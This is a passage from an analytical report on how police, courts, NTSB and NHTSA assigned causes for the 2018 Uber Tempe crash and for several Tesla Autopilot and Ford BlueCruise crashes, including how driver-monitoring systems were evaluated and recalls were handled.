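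When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it left Volvo's systems on. It had moved its own radar to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which braking command should take priority. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when it changed the object's label, accounted for jaywalking and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a manager. Uber could evidently have made many of these changes earlier, though it had stronger reasons to find the time and money after causing a death and suspending testing.

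### What police, prosecutors and the court decided

Tempe police concluded that the crash would not have happened if Vasquez had been watching the road. They counted more than 200 downward glances in about 22 minutes and obtained Hulu records showing that she was streaming the talent show *The Voice*, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018). A later police study found the street bright enough for a driver to see Herzberg long before impact, and prosecutors considered the study in deciding whether to charge Vasquez, according to Phoenix New Times (2019).

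Prosecutors declined to charge Uber as a corporation but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony. Her lawyers argued in a motion that Uber, with help from Arizona's governor and Tempe police, had knowingly put the public and its own operators at risk in the race to build self-driving cars. Phoenix New Times noted that the motion relied heavily on the NTSB's report. The law keeps these reports out of civil damages suits, but it did not stop the defence from using one in a criminal case.

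The two sides also disagreed about which phone Vasquez had been looking at. Her lawyers maintained that *The Voice* was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read a staff messaging app on a work phone on her knee, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If so, the distraction came partly from how Uber communicated with its operators. But Vasquez had told NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she was using the tablet. The tablet's log showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes. NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. It had streaming records for the whole trip and earlier video of her placing a phone in the console, but the phone was out of the camera's view during the drive.

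Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, so no jury decided the case. She received three years' supervised probation. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) left the offence "undesignated", so the court could later class it as a felony or a misdemeanour. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The defence replied that a crash had been only a matter of time once Uber sent her out alone.

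| Body | Question it had to answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe police | Could the person in the driver's seat have avoided the crash? | Yes, by watching the road |
| Prosecutors | Whom should the state charge? | Vasquez, but not Uber |
| NTSB | Why did the crash happen, and what would prevent another? | Vasquez failed to monitor; Uber, Herzberg and Arizona's transportation department contributed |
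| Superior Court | Was Vasquez guilty of the offence in the plea agreement? | Yes, of endangerment |

Only NTSB had the task of explaining the crash as a whole, so these conclusions overlap less than they seem to. The decision not to charge Uber was not a finding that its test programme was safe. Vasquez's conviction for endangerment did not require proof that Vasquez caused Herzberg's death, because endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury.

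### How NTSB worded its conclusions

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

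In its probable cause statement, the NTSB attributed Vasquez's inattention to her phone. In separate findings, it described her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and concluded that Uber's safety culture contributed specifically to that distraction. By the NTSB's own analysis, then, Uber helped bring about the failure that the Board named as the probable cause, but this is not clear from the probable cause statement alone.

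The report as a whole also differs in emphasis from that sentence. Eleven of its 19 findings concern Uber's technology or management, three concern regulation, and only two concern Vasquez's inattention. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, drugs, inexperience and lack of knowledge on her part.

All six recommendations went to organisations and governments:

- NHTSA should require companies to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and should evaluate them, including their plans for monitoring operators.
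- Arizona should make developers apply to test, with a plan for managing operator inattention, and have experts review the applications.
- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, should encourage other states to do the same.
- Uber should finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

NTSB (2019) sent these recommendations in letters to NHTSA's acting administrator, Arizona's governor and the heads of the association and of Uber's self-driving unit. The list of addressees is better evidence of where NTSB thought change was possible than of where it thought the real causes lay. Writing to Vasquez could hardly have prevented future crashes, so an investigator who held her mainly responsible might still have sent the same letters. Arizona had plenty of room for change. The state required no application from companies that tested with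 a person on board, and it had not changed this by the time of the report, although its governor had suspended Uber's testing.

Vice chairman Bruce Landsberg attached a concurring statement that was blunter than the report. He rejected the word "accident" because the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He criticised Vasquez for breaking a phone rule that she knew, but attributed her conduct to her many uneventful trips, adding "Automation complacency!" He used the same phrase of Uber, which had dropped the second person from the car because the tests were going so well. Managers, like operators, can stop checking a system that has worked for months. Landsberg also criticised Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and NHTSA's reluctance to regulate. He nevertheless agreed with the Board's conclusion and did not propose a different probable cause.

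### Whether an attentive operator had time to act

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green accepts most of NTSB's analysis but rejects its conclusion that the probable cause was the supervisor looking away from the road. Green argues that looking away was the natural result of dozens of uneventful laps, and that it "had no effect on the outcome" because very few supervisors would have avoided hitting Herzberg even if they had been watching the road.

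The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have been able to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. When radar first detected Herzberg, the car was at the end of a curve, where drivers seldom look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, as Herzberg was entering the lane to its left. From then on, a driver scanning the road normally should have been able to see her. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time.

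Green's *Death By Uber 3* cites a 2009 simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson to show that supervisors are slower than this. When another vehicle approached from the side, people driving by hand responded in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising automation took about 2.4 seconds, which would miss NTSB's deadline.

However, the deadline looks too strict. NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact, but a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. Two seconds before impact, the car was about 125 feet away and needed only about 70 feet to stop. Measured by distance, full braking could have begun as late as 1.2 seconds before impact, which gives an attentive operator about 2.7 seconds on the straight. Green's typical supervisor would just have braked in time if the brakes engaged almost immediately. Braking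 slightly later would still have made the impact less severe.

Herzberg was also hard to see. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. In a police test after the crash, an officer driving the same car spotted a similarly dressed colleague from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and taking part in a visibility test. Herzberg appears in the dashcam video only about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited at night found the street considerably brighter than it looks in the video.

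Most drivers in the Volvo track experiments avoided the obstacle with about this much time. They knew they were in a study, so a lone operator at night would probably do worse, but the result is still hard to reconcile with Green's "very few". Green also concedes in *Death By Uber 3* that watching the road would have improved the odds, which contradicts the claim that looking away made no difference. NTSB's "likely" is plausible but less certain than it sounds, and Vasquez's inattention belongs among the causes.

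### Whether the findings support the ranking

The NTSB asked whether the crash would probably have been avoided if Vasquez had been attentive. By the same test, several of Uber's decisions were also causes. With Volvo's braking switched on, the car would probably have missed Herzberg. Software that kept her earlier positions might well have predicted her path. A second person in the car, or regular checks of the video, might have stopped the phone use weeks earlier, although nobody has simulated that. The test doesn't rank causes, so it can't establish that Vasquez's inattention was the main one.

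Green suspects that NTSB ranked the causes by how close they were in time to the crash. If so, Green points out, the Board was inconsistent, because Herzberg's crossing and the software's errors were just as close. Green also cites a 2009 study by Holden of 27 accidents that NTSB investigated. The Board named a person as the cause in 26 of them. That may indicate a habit of ranking people first, although in some of those accidents the person may well have deserved it.

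Some of Green's criticism of NTSB is inaccurate. Several NTSB findings deal with the software's failure, which Green says NTSB left out, although the probable cause and contributing factors do not name it. Green also attributes Landsberg's remarks to the Board. NTSB describes the car as a prototype intended for Level 4, and Uber had told its operators to watch the road continuously, but Green treats it as a Level 3 vehicle whose supervisor could expect a timely request to take over. Green assigns blame by asking who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the crash, and places both Uber and Herzberg ahead of Vasquez.

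A better defence of the NTSB's conclusion than timing is that people expect a prototype to make mistakes, which is why Uber put a person in the car. On this view, the software's error was part of normal testing, and the crash happened because the safeguard, an attentive operator, was missing. Vasquez knew the rule against phones and had been trained for this hazard. Streaming a television programme is also much more deliberate than losing concentration, and research on vigilance doesn't show that it was inevitable.

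This defence is weak because NTSB expected the human safeguard to fail too. Its report describes humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. If an expected software error counts as background, it is hard to see why an expected human error should count as the probable cause. Uber relied on an unreliable monitor to catch the mistakes of unreliable software, and it had removed or neglected most of the measures that could have compensated for either.

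NTSB's findings would therefore have supported a different statement of the cause, such as "Uber's reliance on a single operator whose attention it did not check, and that operator's failure to watch the road", but they don't require it. Someone who thinks a cause should be the clearest breach of duty can reasonably keep Vasquez first, while someone looking for the most effective place to intervene would start with Uber.

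## Tesla Autopilot and Ford BlueCruise crashes

Private drivers who use a Level 2 system have no employer like Uber, so an investigator who looks beyond the driver will examine the manufacturer and the regulator. Between 2017 and 2026, the NTSB determined probable causes for four crashes of Teslas using Autopilot and two of Fords using BlueCruise. Both systems combine adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, with steering that keeps the car in its lane. BlueCruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways.

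### The six crashes

The first crash happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S, which went under the trailer and lost its roof. The driver, Joshua Brown, died. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected force from Brown's hands on the steering wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

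NTSB's *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck* describes a milder crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018. A Tesla Model S was following a vehicle that changed lanes to go around a parked fire truck. The Tesla accelerated and hit the truck at about 31 mph, but the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

Two months later, in Mountain View, California, a Model X on Autopilot left its lane and entered the paved triangle between the highway and an exit ramp. It was going about 71 mph when it hit a damaged crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier, and the driver died. A phone game had probably distracted the driver, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*.

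The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 closely resembled the one in Williston. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a truck that rolled past a stop sign and crossed the highway at about 11 mph. A Model 3 travelling at 69 mph drove under the trailer without braking, killing the car's driver.

Both Ford crashes involved a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode at night. In San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024, the Ford hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, but the NTSB found that the Ford's driver was not intoxicated.

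Eight days later in Philadelphia, a Mach-E travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit a car that had stopped behind another, apparently to help with a breakdown. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone.

| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors | Where system design appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Truck driver did not give way; car driver was inattentive because of overreliance on automation | Autopilot's design, which allowed long disengagement and use against Tesla's guidance | Contributing |
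| Culver City, 2018 | Driver did not respond, because of inattention and overreliance; Autopilot's design allowed disengagement; driver used it against Tesla's guidance | None listed | Probable cause |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot steered out of the lane because of system limitations; driver did not respond, because of distraction and overreliance | Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement (a damaged barrier made the injuries worse) | Both |
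| Delray Beach, 2019 | Truck driver did not give way; car driver was inattentive because of overreliance | Autopilot's design; Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use it; NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking safeguards | Contributing |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Driver did not respond, because of distraction, probably by the navigation system, stemming from overreliance and disengagement | The car's inability to detect and respond to the stopped Honda; the Honda's position | Contributing, but only for hazard detection |
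| Philadelphia, 2024 | Driver did not respond, because of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction stemming from overreliance and misuse | Speeding; Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise | Contributing, but only for speed control |

### Whether the wording moved

In all six probable causes, the Board included the driver's failure to respond and attributed it at least partly to overreliance on automation. The Board explained less in its probable cause for Tempe, where it attributed Vasquez's inattention only to her phone.

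The Williston and Delray Beach crashes make the best comparison because they were so alike. The Board gave nearly identical probable causes but changed the contributing factors. In 2017 it wrote that Autopilot's design had contributed to Brown's overreliance. In 2020 it wrote that the design had contributed to the crash, and it added Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify safeguards. IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* reports that by 2020 the Board's members were frustrated because Tesla had ignored their earlier recommendations and NHTSA had not acted on them.

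Between those two reports, the Board twice included Autopilot in the probable cause itself. For Culver City, it listed Autopilot's design alongside the driver's inattention. For Mountain View, it listed Autopilot's steering first, probably because the car had steered out of a clear lane and toward the barrier.

In 2026 the NTSB shifted back towards attributing crashes to the driver. San Antonio resembled Culver City in that an inattentive driver hit a stationary vehicle that the vehicle ahead had just avoided. The probable cause for Culver City included a design that let the driver disengage from the driving task, whereas the only design problem listed among the probable cause or contributing factors for San Antonio was the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda. Yet the NTSB also found that Ford's driver monitoring "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction", and that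 in Philadelphia it would have let the driver use a phone without an alert. It is hard to see why the NTSB counted ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor in the Mountain View crash but not in San Antonio.

Ford's cars watched drivers' eyes with a camera, which the Board considered an improvement on relying only on the steering wheel, and both drivers received alerts in the last half-minute before they crashed. The Philadelphia driver was also drunk and speeding. These may have been the Board's reasons, but they don't explain why it dropped regulators from the list. The Board found that a lack of federal guidance had led to safety-critical gaps in the design of Level 2 systems, a broader criticism of government than it made after Delray Beach. In the NTSB (2026) press release, Board chair Jennifer Homendy called on both manufacturers and federal regulators to act.

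The Board included the driver's failure in the probable cause of all six crashes, but system design became more prominent in its wording until early 2020 and less prominent afterwards. With so few crashes, differences in the facts could account for much of this change.

The evidence for "overreliance" is also uneven. In San Antonio, a camera recorded where the driver looked. In Williston, Culver City and Delray Beach, the drivers did not respond to obvious hazards that attentive drivers would have had time to avoid, and NTSB inferred from this that they were disengaged. This is the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised. Brown's 25 seconds of detected steering are independent evidence of what his hands were doing, but they can't show whether he saw the truck.

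Even when the Board names contributing factors, a headline can omit them. When the Board announced its Williston findings, Lowy (2017) reported them under the headline *Investigators fault driver in Tesla Autopilot crash*, but the article opened by saying that Autopilot's design limitations had played a major role.

### How a car checks that its driver is watching

A driver monitoring system has to infer attention from something a sensor can measure. The older method uses steering torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the wheel. If the sensor detects no torque for a certain time, the car displays a warning and then makes it more insistent. Six manufacturers, including Tesla, relied on torque alone when the Board first asked them for a better method after the Williston crash.

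Torque on the steering wheel shows that someone is holding it, but is weak evidence that they are watching the road. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. Where video was available, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, every car registered hands on the wheel before impact, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds beforehand. Four of the 11 cars gave no attention alert during the period of Autopilot use that ended in the crash. In a wider set of 43 crashes with detailed logs, 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second.

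Most of these drivers had apparently done what the monitoring system required. The results fit the Volvo track experiments, where requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them respond earlier. A coder with only a torque log might therefore record the driver as attentive.

A camera gets closer to what matters. In the Mach-E, a camera on top of the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head while BlueCruise is on, and software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the central screen or the footwell. Only the windshield counts as attentive. NTSB describes how the alerts escalate if the driver keeps looking elsewhere:

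1. After five seconds, the car displays a warning. It also sounds a chime, unless the driver is looking at the instrument display, where the warning appears.
2. A driver who keeps looking at the instrument display gets the chime three seconds later.
3. The car then adds a continuous sound and a warning that the driver can feel.
4. Finally, it brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it can't see the lane lines.

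When BlueCruise requires hands on the wheel, the car also checks steering torque and displays its first warning if it detects none for 15 seconds. Ford did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or impairment, so the system could not have detected that the Philadelphia driver was drunk.

### Two drivers who passed the camera's check

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station, which the car would have displayed on its central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The five-second timer restarted whenever the camera registered a look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds, so the driver got no alert in that time. The software classified the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

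Each look at the screen lasted no more than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for using in-car devices, but the driver spent too little time watching the road between looks. The driver told police they had seen "a black thing, and that's about all", and later told Ford they had paid attention to the road.

Under this timer, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance at the road for 0.2 seconds without getting an alert, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 530 feet each time the driver looked away.

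The driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after looking away for at least five seconds. NTSB calculated that the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But to trigger the earlier alert, the driver must have looked away at least 34 seconds before the crash, so that total covers a slightly longer period.

The NTSB compared Ford's system with the requirements of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. The NTSB cites the October 2025 version of those requirements, which came more than three years after Ford's 2022 model.

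| | BlueCruise in the 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to restart the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Counted as looking at the road | Detected |

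Under Euro NCAP's three-second limit, both San Antonio alerts would have come at least two seconds earlier. The limit on repeated looks away from the road might have produced another alert, depending on whether the driver looked at the road for two full seconds at any point between the two alerts. An extra alert might not have been enough, though, since the driver was looking at the screen three seconds after the second alert.

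In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver looking towards the windshield throughout the last five seconds before impact. A still image taken two seconds before shows the driver facing forward with both eyes open, holding a partly visible rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

NTSB investigators tested whether the camera system could have mistaken a look at a phone for a look at the road. They put a volunteer in another Mach-E, adjusted the seat and wheel to match the driver's posture, and asked the volunteer to look at markers on the windshield and dashboard and at a phone resting on top of the wheel. When the volunteer looked at the phone, the software classified the gaze as "Front Windshield", whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera faced the driver from the steering column and could not see anything between the top of the wheel and the windshield. The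 software did correctly classify looks at a point just below the windshield as off the road.

The test shows that the driver could have used a phone this way without triggering an alert, but not that the driver did. The object in the photograph was only partly visible, and the NTSB called phone use "likely". Someone who saw only the car's record would conclude that an attentive driver had driven into a stopped car.

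### Ratings and standards for driver monitoring

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, began rating Level 2 systems in 2024. Its tests cover how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether someone can fool it by hanging a weight on the steering wheel. Consumer Reports began its own ratings in 2023. The two organisations disagreed about some cars, but according to NTSB, both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems. A system could evidently get these ratings even if a fifth of a second was enough to restart its timer.

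In a 2024 IIHS study by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, which NTSB cites, the share of owners comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. Owners who were more comfortable with this reported doing more non-driving activities. The answers are self-reported, and different brands may attract different drivers, but a gap this large makes it less plausible that misplaced trust comes only from the individual driver.

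US law sets no performance standard for driver monitoring. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. In July 2025, NHTSA told the Board that SAE had shown little interest and that the agency was continuing research on its own. The European Union has required distraction-warning systems in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. In its Ford report, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at a phone from looking at the road, and alerts drivers early enough to limit the time they spend looking away.

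### NHTSA's investigations of Autopilot

The NTSB can only recommend changes, but NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk.

NHTSA began its first Autopilot inquiry in June 2016, after the Williston crash, and examined automatic braking and Autopilot in the Model S and Model X. It closed the inquiry in 2017 without finding a defect. That year, NTSB named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor in the Williston crash. These conclusions are compatible because a design can contribute to a crash without meeting the legal test for a defect, but they gave Tesla little reason to change its driver monitoring.

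NHTSA opened a second inquiry in August 2021, after 11 reported crashes into vehicles at emergency scenes. It asked Tesla and 12 other manufacturers for information and reviewed 191 crashes of many kinds in detail. It excluded 85 because of outside factors or insufficient evidence. In about half of the other 106, the driver did not intervene when needed or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, the main factor appeared to be the use of Autopilot in conditions where Tesla's manual warned of limitations, such as rain or roads other than limited-access highways.

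In June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA22-002). In many of the crashes, the driver had not followed the manual, but NHTSA wrote that misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly when the manufacturer could foresee the misuse from the system's design or operation. Because a Level 2 system depends on its driver for safety, NHTSA treated likely driver behavior as something the manufacturer had to design for.

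NHTSA closed the analysis in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) gives the results for crashes reported up to the end of August 2023:

| Result of NHTSA's review | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Set aside: too little data, another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not in use, or unrelated | 489 |
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
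| Tesla left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer | 111 |
| Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| **Total** | **956** |

NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes, with 14 deaths, in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. It concluded that Autopilot's strong steering and easy activation gave drivers great confidence, but that the system did too little to keep them attentive. According to NHTSA, the resulting "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do led to this misuse and to avoidable crashes.

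The 467 crashes that NHTSA kept show that supervision can fail in more than one way. Fewer than half were collisions with a hazard that an attentive driver had time to respond to. In another 111, the driver had accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering. This is typically a problem of not knowing who is in control, which a code for inattention would describe badly. NHTSA did not relate the crashes to the miles people drove with Autopilot, so they can't show whether it is more dangerous than driving by hand.

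### What drivers were told and what manufacturers could foresee

Tesla and Ford both maintain that the driver is responsible. After NTSB announced its Williston findings, Tesla promised to keep telling customers that Autopilot is "not a fully self-driving technology" and that they must stay attentive (Fortune, 2017). In 2024, Tesla still told owners that they must be ready to intervene at all times (Associated Press, 2024). Ford's manual says drivers are responsible for watching the road and warns against using any hand-held device. NHTSA took a similar position in 2020, when it responded to the Delray Beach findings by repeating that every vehicle on sale required a human driver to stay in control.

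This position has a reasonable argument behind it. Only the driver can look up at the critical moment, and the driver has agreed to do so. The Mountain View driver was playing a game, and the Philadelphia driver was drunk and travelling 27 mph over the limit. Better monitoring might have helped either of them, but it is odd to hold a manufacturer mainly responsible for conduct that is dangerous in any car. Stricter controls also burden drivers who supervise properly, for example with needless alerts.

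The San Antonio crash is harder for Ford to defend. The driver was sober, familiar with the car and apparently looking at directions on a screen Ford had installed. NTSB classified this as disengagement within the limits of Ford's monitoring system, as opposed to the intentional misuse in Philadelphia.

Ford's warnings were also less specific than they could have been. The manual warned of reduced detection of unlit vehicles at night, but did not state that adaptive cruise control would ignore stopped vehicles above 65 mph. Above that speed, the system does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid unnecessary sudden braking, because signs and bridges can look like stopped vehicles to the sensors. The same concern led Uber to delay emergency braking. Ford also told NTSB that it would not expect the current generation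 of automatic emergency braking to respond to a stopped car in conditions like those of the two crashes.

A driver could therefore read the manual, know that they must watch the road, and still expect the car to slow for a stopped vehicle as it had for moving ones. That expectation led attentive drivers to crash on the Volvo track. The NTSB concluded that expecting drivers to weigh these limitations is not an effective safety strategy.

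Foreseeable misuse is use that breaks the instructions in a way the manufacturer could have expected. If misuse is foreseeable, a warning doesn't end the manufacturer's responsibility, but that doesn't settle how much the manufacturer must do. Drink-driving is foreseeable, yet few people think that every car without an alcohol sensor is defective, so investigators also need a standard for adequate prevention. NHTSA found one partly by comparing Tesla with its competitors, which let it argue that Autopilot's checks were too weak for the amount of control the system took over. NTSB used a comparison with Euro NCAP in a similar way for Ford, although many other manufacturers might also have fallen short of that standard in 2022.

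Some safeguards don't depend on monitoring. Ford restricts hands-free mode to mapped highways, whereas the NTSB criticised Tesla after the Delray Beach crash for leaving such limits to the driver. But Ford allowed BlueCruise to run with automatic emergency braking switched off. It also let drivers turn off the feature that follows speed limits, or set it up to 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB inferred that this feature was off in the Philadelphia crash. Even if it had been on, it could have allowed 65 mph in the 45 mph work zone.

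### The 2023 recall and whether it worked

NHTSA began discussing its findings with Tesla in October 2023. On 12 December, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered about two million US vehicles with any version of Autopilot. In its filing, Tesla wrote that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It promised a software update to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about whether Autopilot was on.

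This was a limited concession. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that Tesla said in the same filing that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings. NHTSA nevertheless wrote that its own analysis aligned with Tesla's conclusion. Tesla agreed to change the software as part of the recall, but Tesla and NHTSA never agreed on why the crashes had happened.

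On the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened an investigation into the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that already had the update, and concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

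NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed request for information in May 2024. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), when NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they could not identify any difference in when the warnings started before and after the update. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

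Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the update failed, because nobody knows how many would have happened without it. The test result is better evidence, but it applies only to a covered camera, and a driver with an uncovered one might have received earlier warnings. Perhaps the clearest weakness is that part of the remedy is optional, because the drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot are also likely to leave that part off.

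By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit could reach so many cars. The percentage doesn't measure whether drivers of the updated cars now pay more attention.

### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has since begun investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver assistance software. Drivers must still watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name after complaints that it was misleading.

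The Associated Press article *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) describes two NHTSA investigations of the software. The first, opened in 2024, concerns crashes in fog and other poor visibility in which the system failed to alert drivers to take control. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis in spring 2026, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. The second, opened in 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the software. The incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries.

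In EA22-002, NHTSA asked whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers watching the road. In these two investigations, it is also asking whether the software warns drivers when its view is too poor, and whether it makes driving errors that they have to catch. Even an attentive driver would have to notice an error such as an illegal turn and correct it in time. If the car moves suddenly, the driver may have less than the eight seconds for which many of the emergency scenes were visible.

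NHTSA's records also list 46 special investigations of individual crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance or self-driving technology over the past decade, more than a dozen of them fatal. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal US crashes from redacted NHTSA filings. However, a report that the software was engaged does not by itself establish what caused a crash. After a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the driver told police that Full Self-Driving was on, but NTSB found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

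## How road-crash records assign a cause

The NTSB and NHTSA closely examined the crashes described so far. For most crashes, the only investigator is a police officer, who fills in a form. According to NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2020), police reported about 6,734,000 crashes in the US in 2018, and many national statistics start with what officers wrote on those forms.

### From the police form to the fatality database

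Texas crash records list contributing factors for each vehicle. The state transportation department's table *Crashes by Unit Contributing Factor* shows that, in rural crashes in 2018, "changed lane when unsafe" applied to 6,806 vehicles, a wild animal on the road to 8,141, and defective or missing headlamps to 64. An officer can see most of these factors at the roadside or learn them from a short conversation, but has little chance of finding out how many months a driver's lane-centring system had worked without a fault, or what the manufacturer knew about how owners used it.

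If someone dies within 30 days, the crash also enters the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS). NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System Analytical User’s Manual, 1975-2023* (2025) describes it as a census of fatal crashes on public roads since 1975. FARS records multiple factors rather than a single cause, with separate files for driver-related factors, distraction, impairment, traffic violations, obstructed vision, vehicle factors, and what pedestrians and cyclists were doing. NHTSA also refines the codes. In 2023, it split "aggressive driving/road rage" into two driver factors and separated drivers fleeing the police from police officers in pursuit.

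For a crash like the one in Tempe, FARS can record the operator's distraction and the pedestrian's impairment. It has no separate file for an employer's or manufacturer's decisions, or for automation, so details about automation would have to go in the general entries for the vehicle or driver. An entry recording that automation was on would not by itself show whether the person in the driver's seat was supposed to be monitoring it.

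The officer would also need to know that the automation was on. After the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash, the driver told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph, according to NTSB, but the car had recorded 72 mph. Police could not get information about the system, and NTSB concluded that local police in general still cannot access such data. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities Notice and Request for Comment* describes a plan to combine state crash records with separate information about driver assistance systems. That could help show which systems a car had, but not whether the driver was using them.

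### The critical reason and the 94 percent figure

The best-known statistic about driver error comes from NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008). Its researchers monitored emergency radio traffic and tried to reach crashes before the police had cleared the scene. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles and recorded at least 600 items of data. The published results cover 5,471 crashes from July 2005 to December 2007, weighted to represent about 2.2 million nationwide.

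The researchers treated each crash as a simplified chain of events and coded four main things:

1. The vehicle's movement just beforehand, such as going straight.
2. The critical pre-crash event, which made the collision unavoidable, such as losing control.
3. The critical reason, which is the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the chain.
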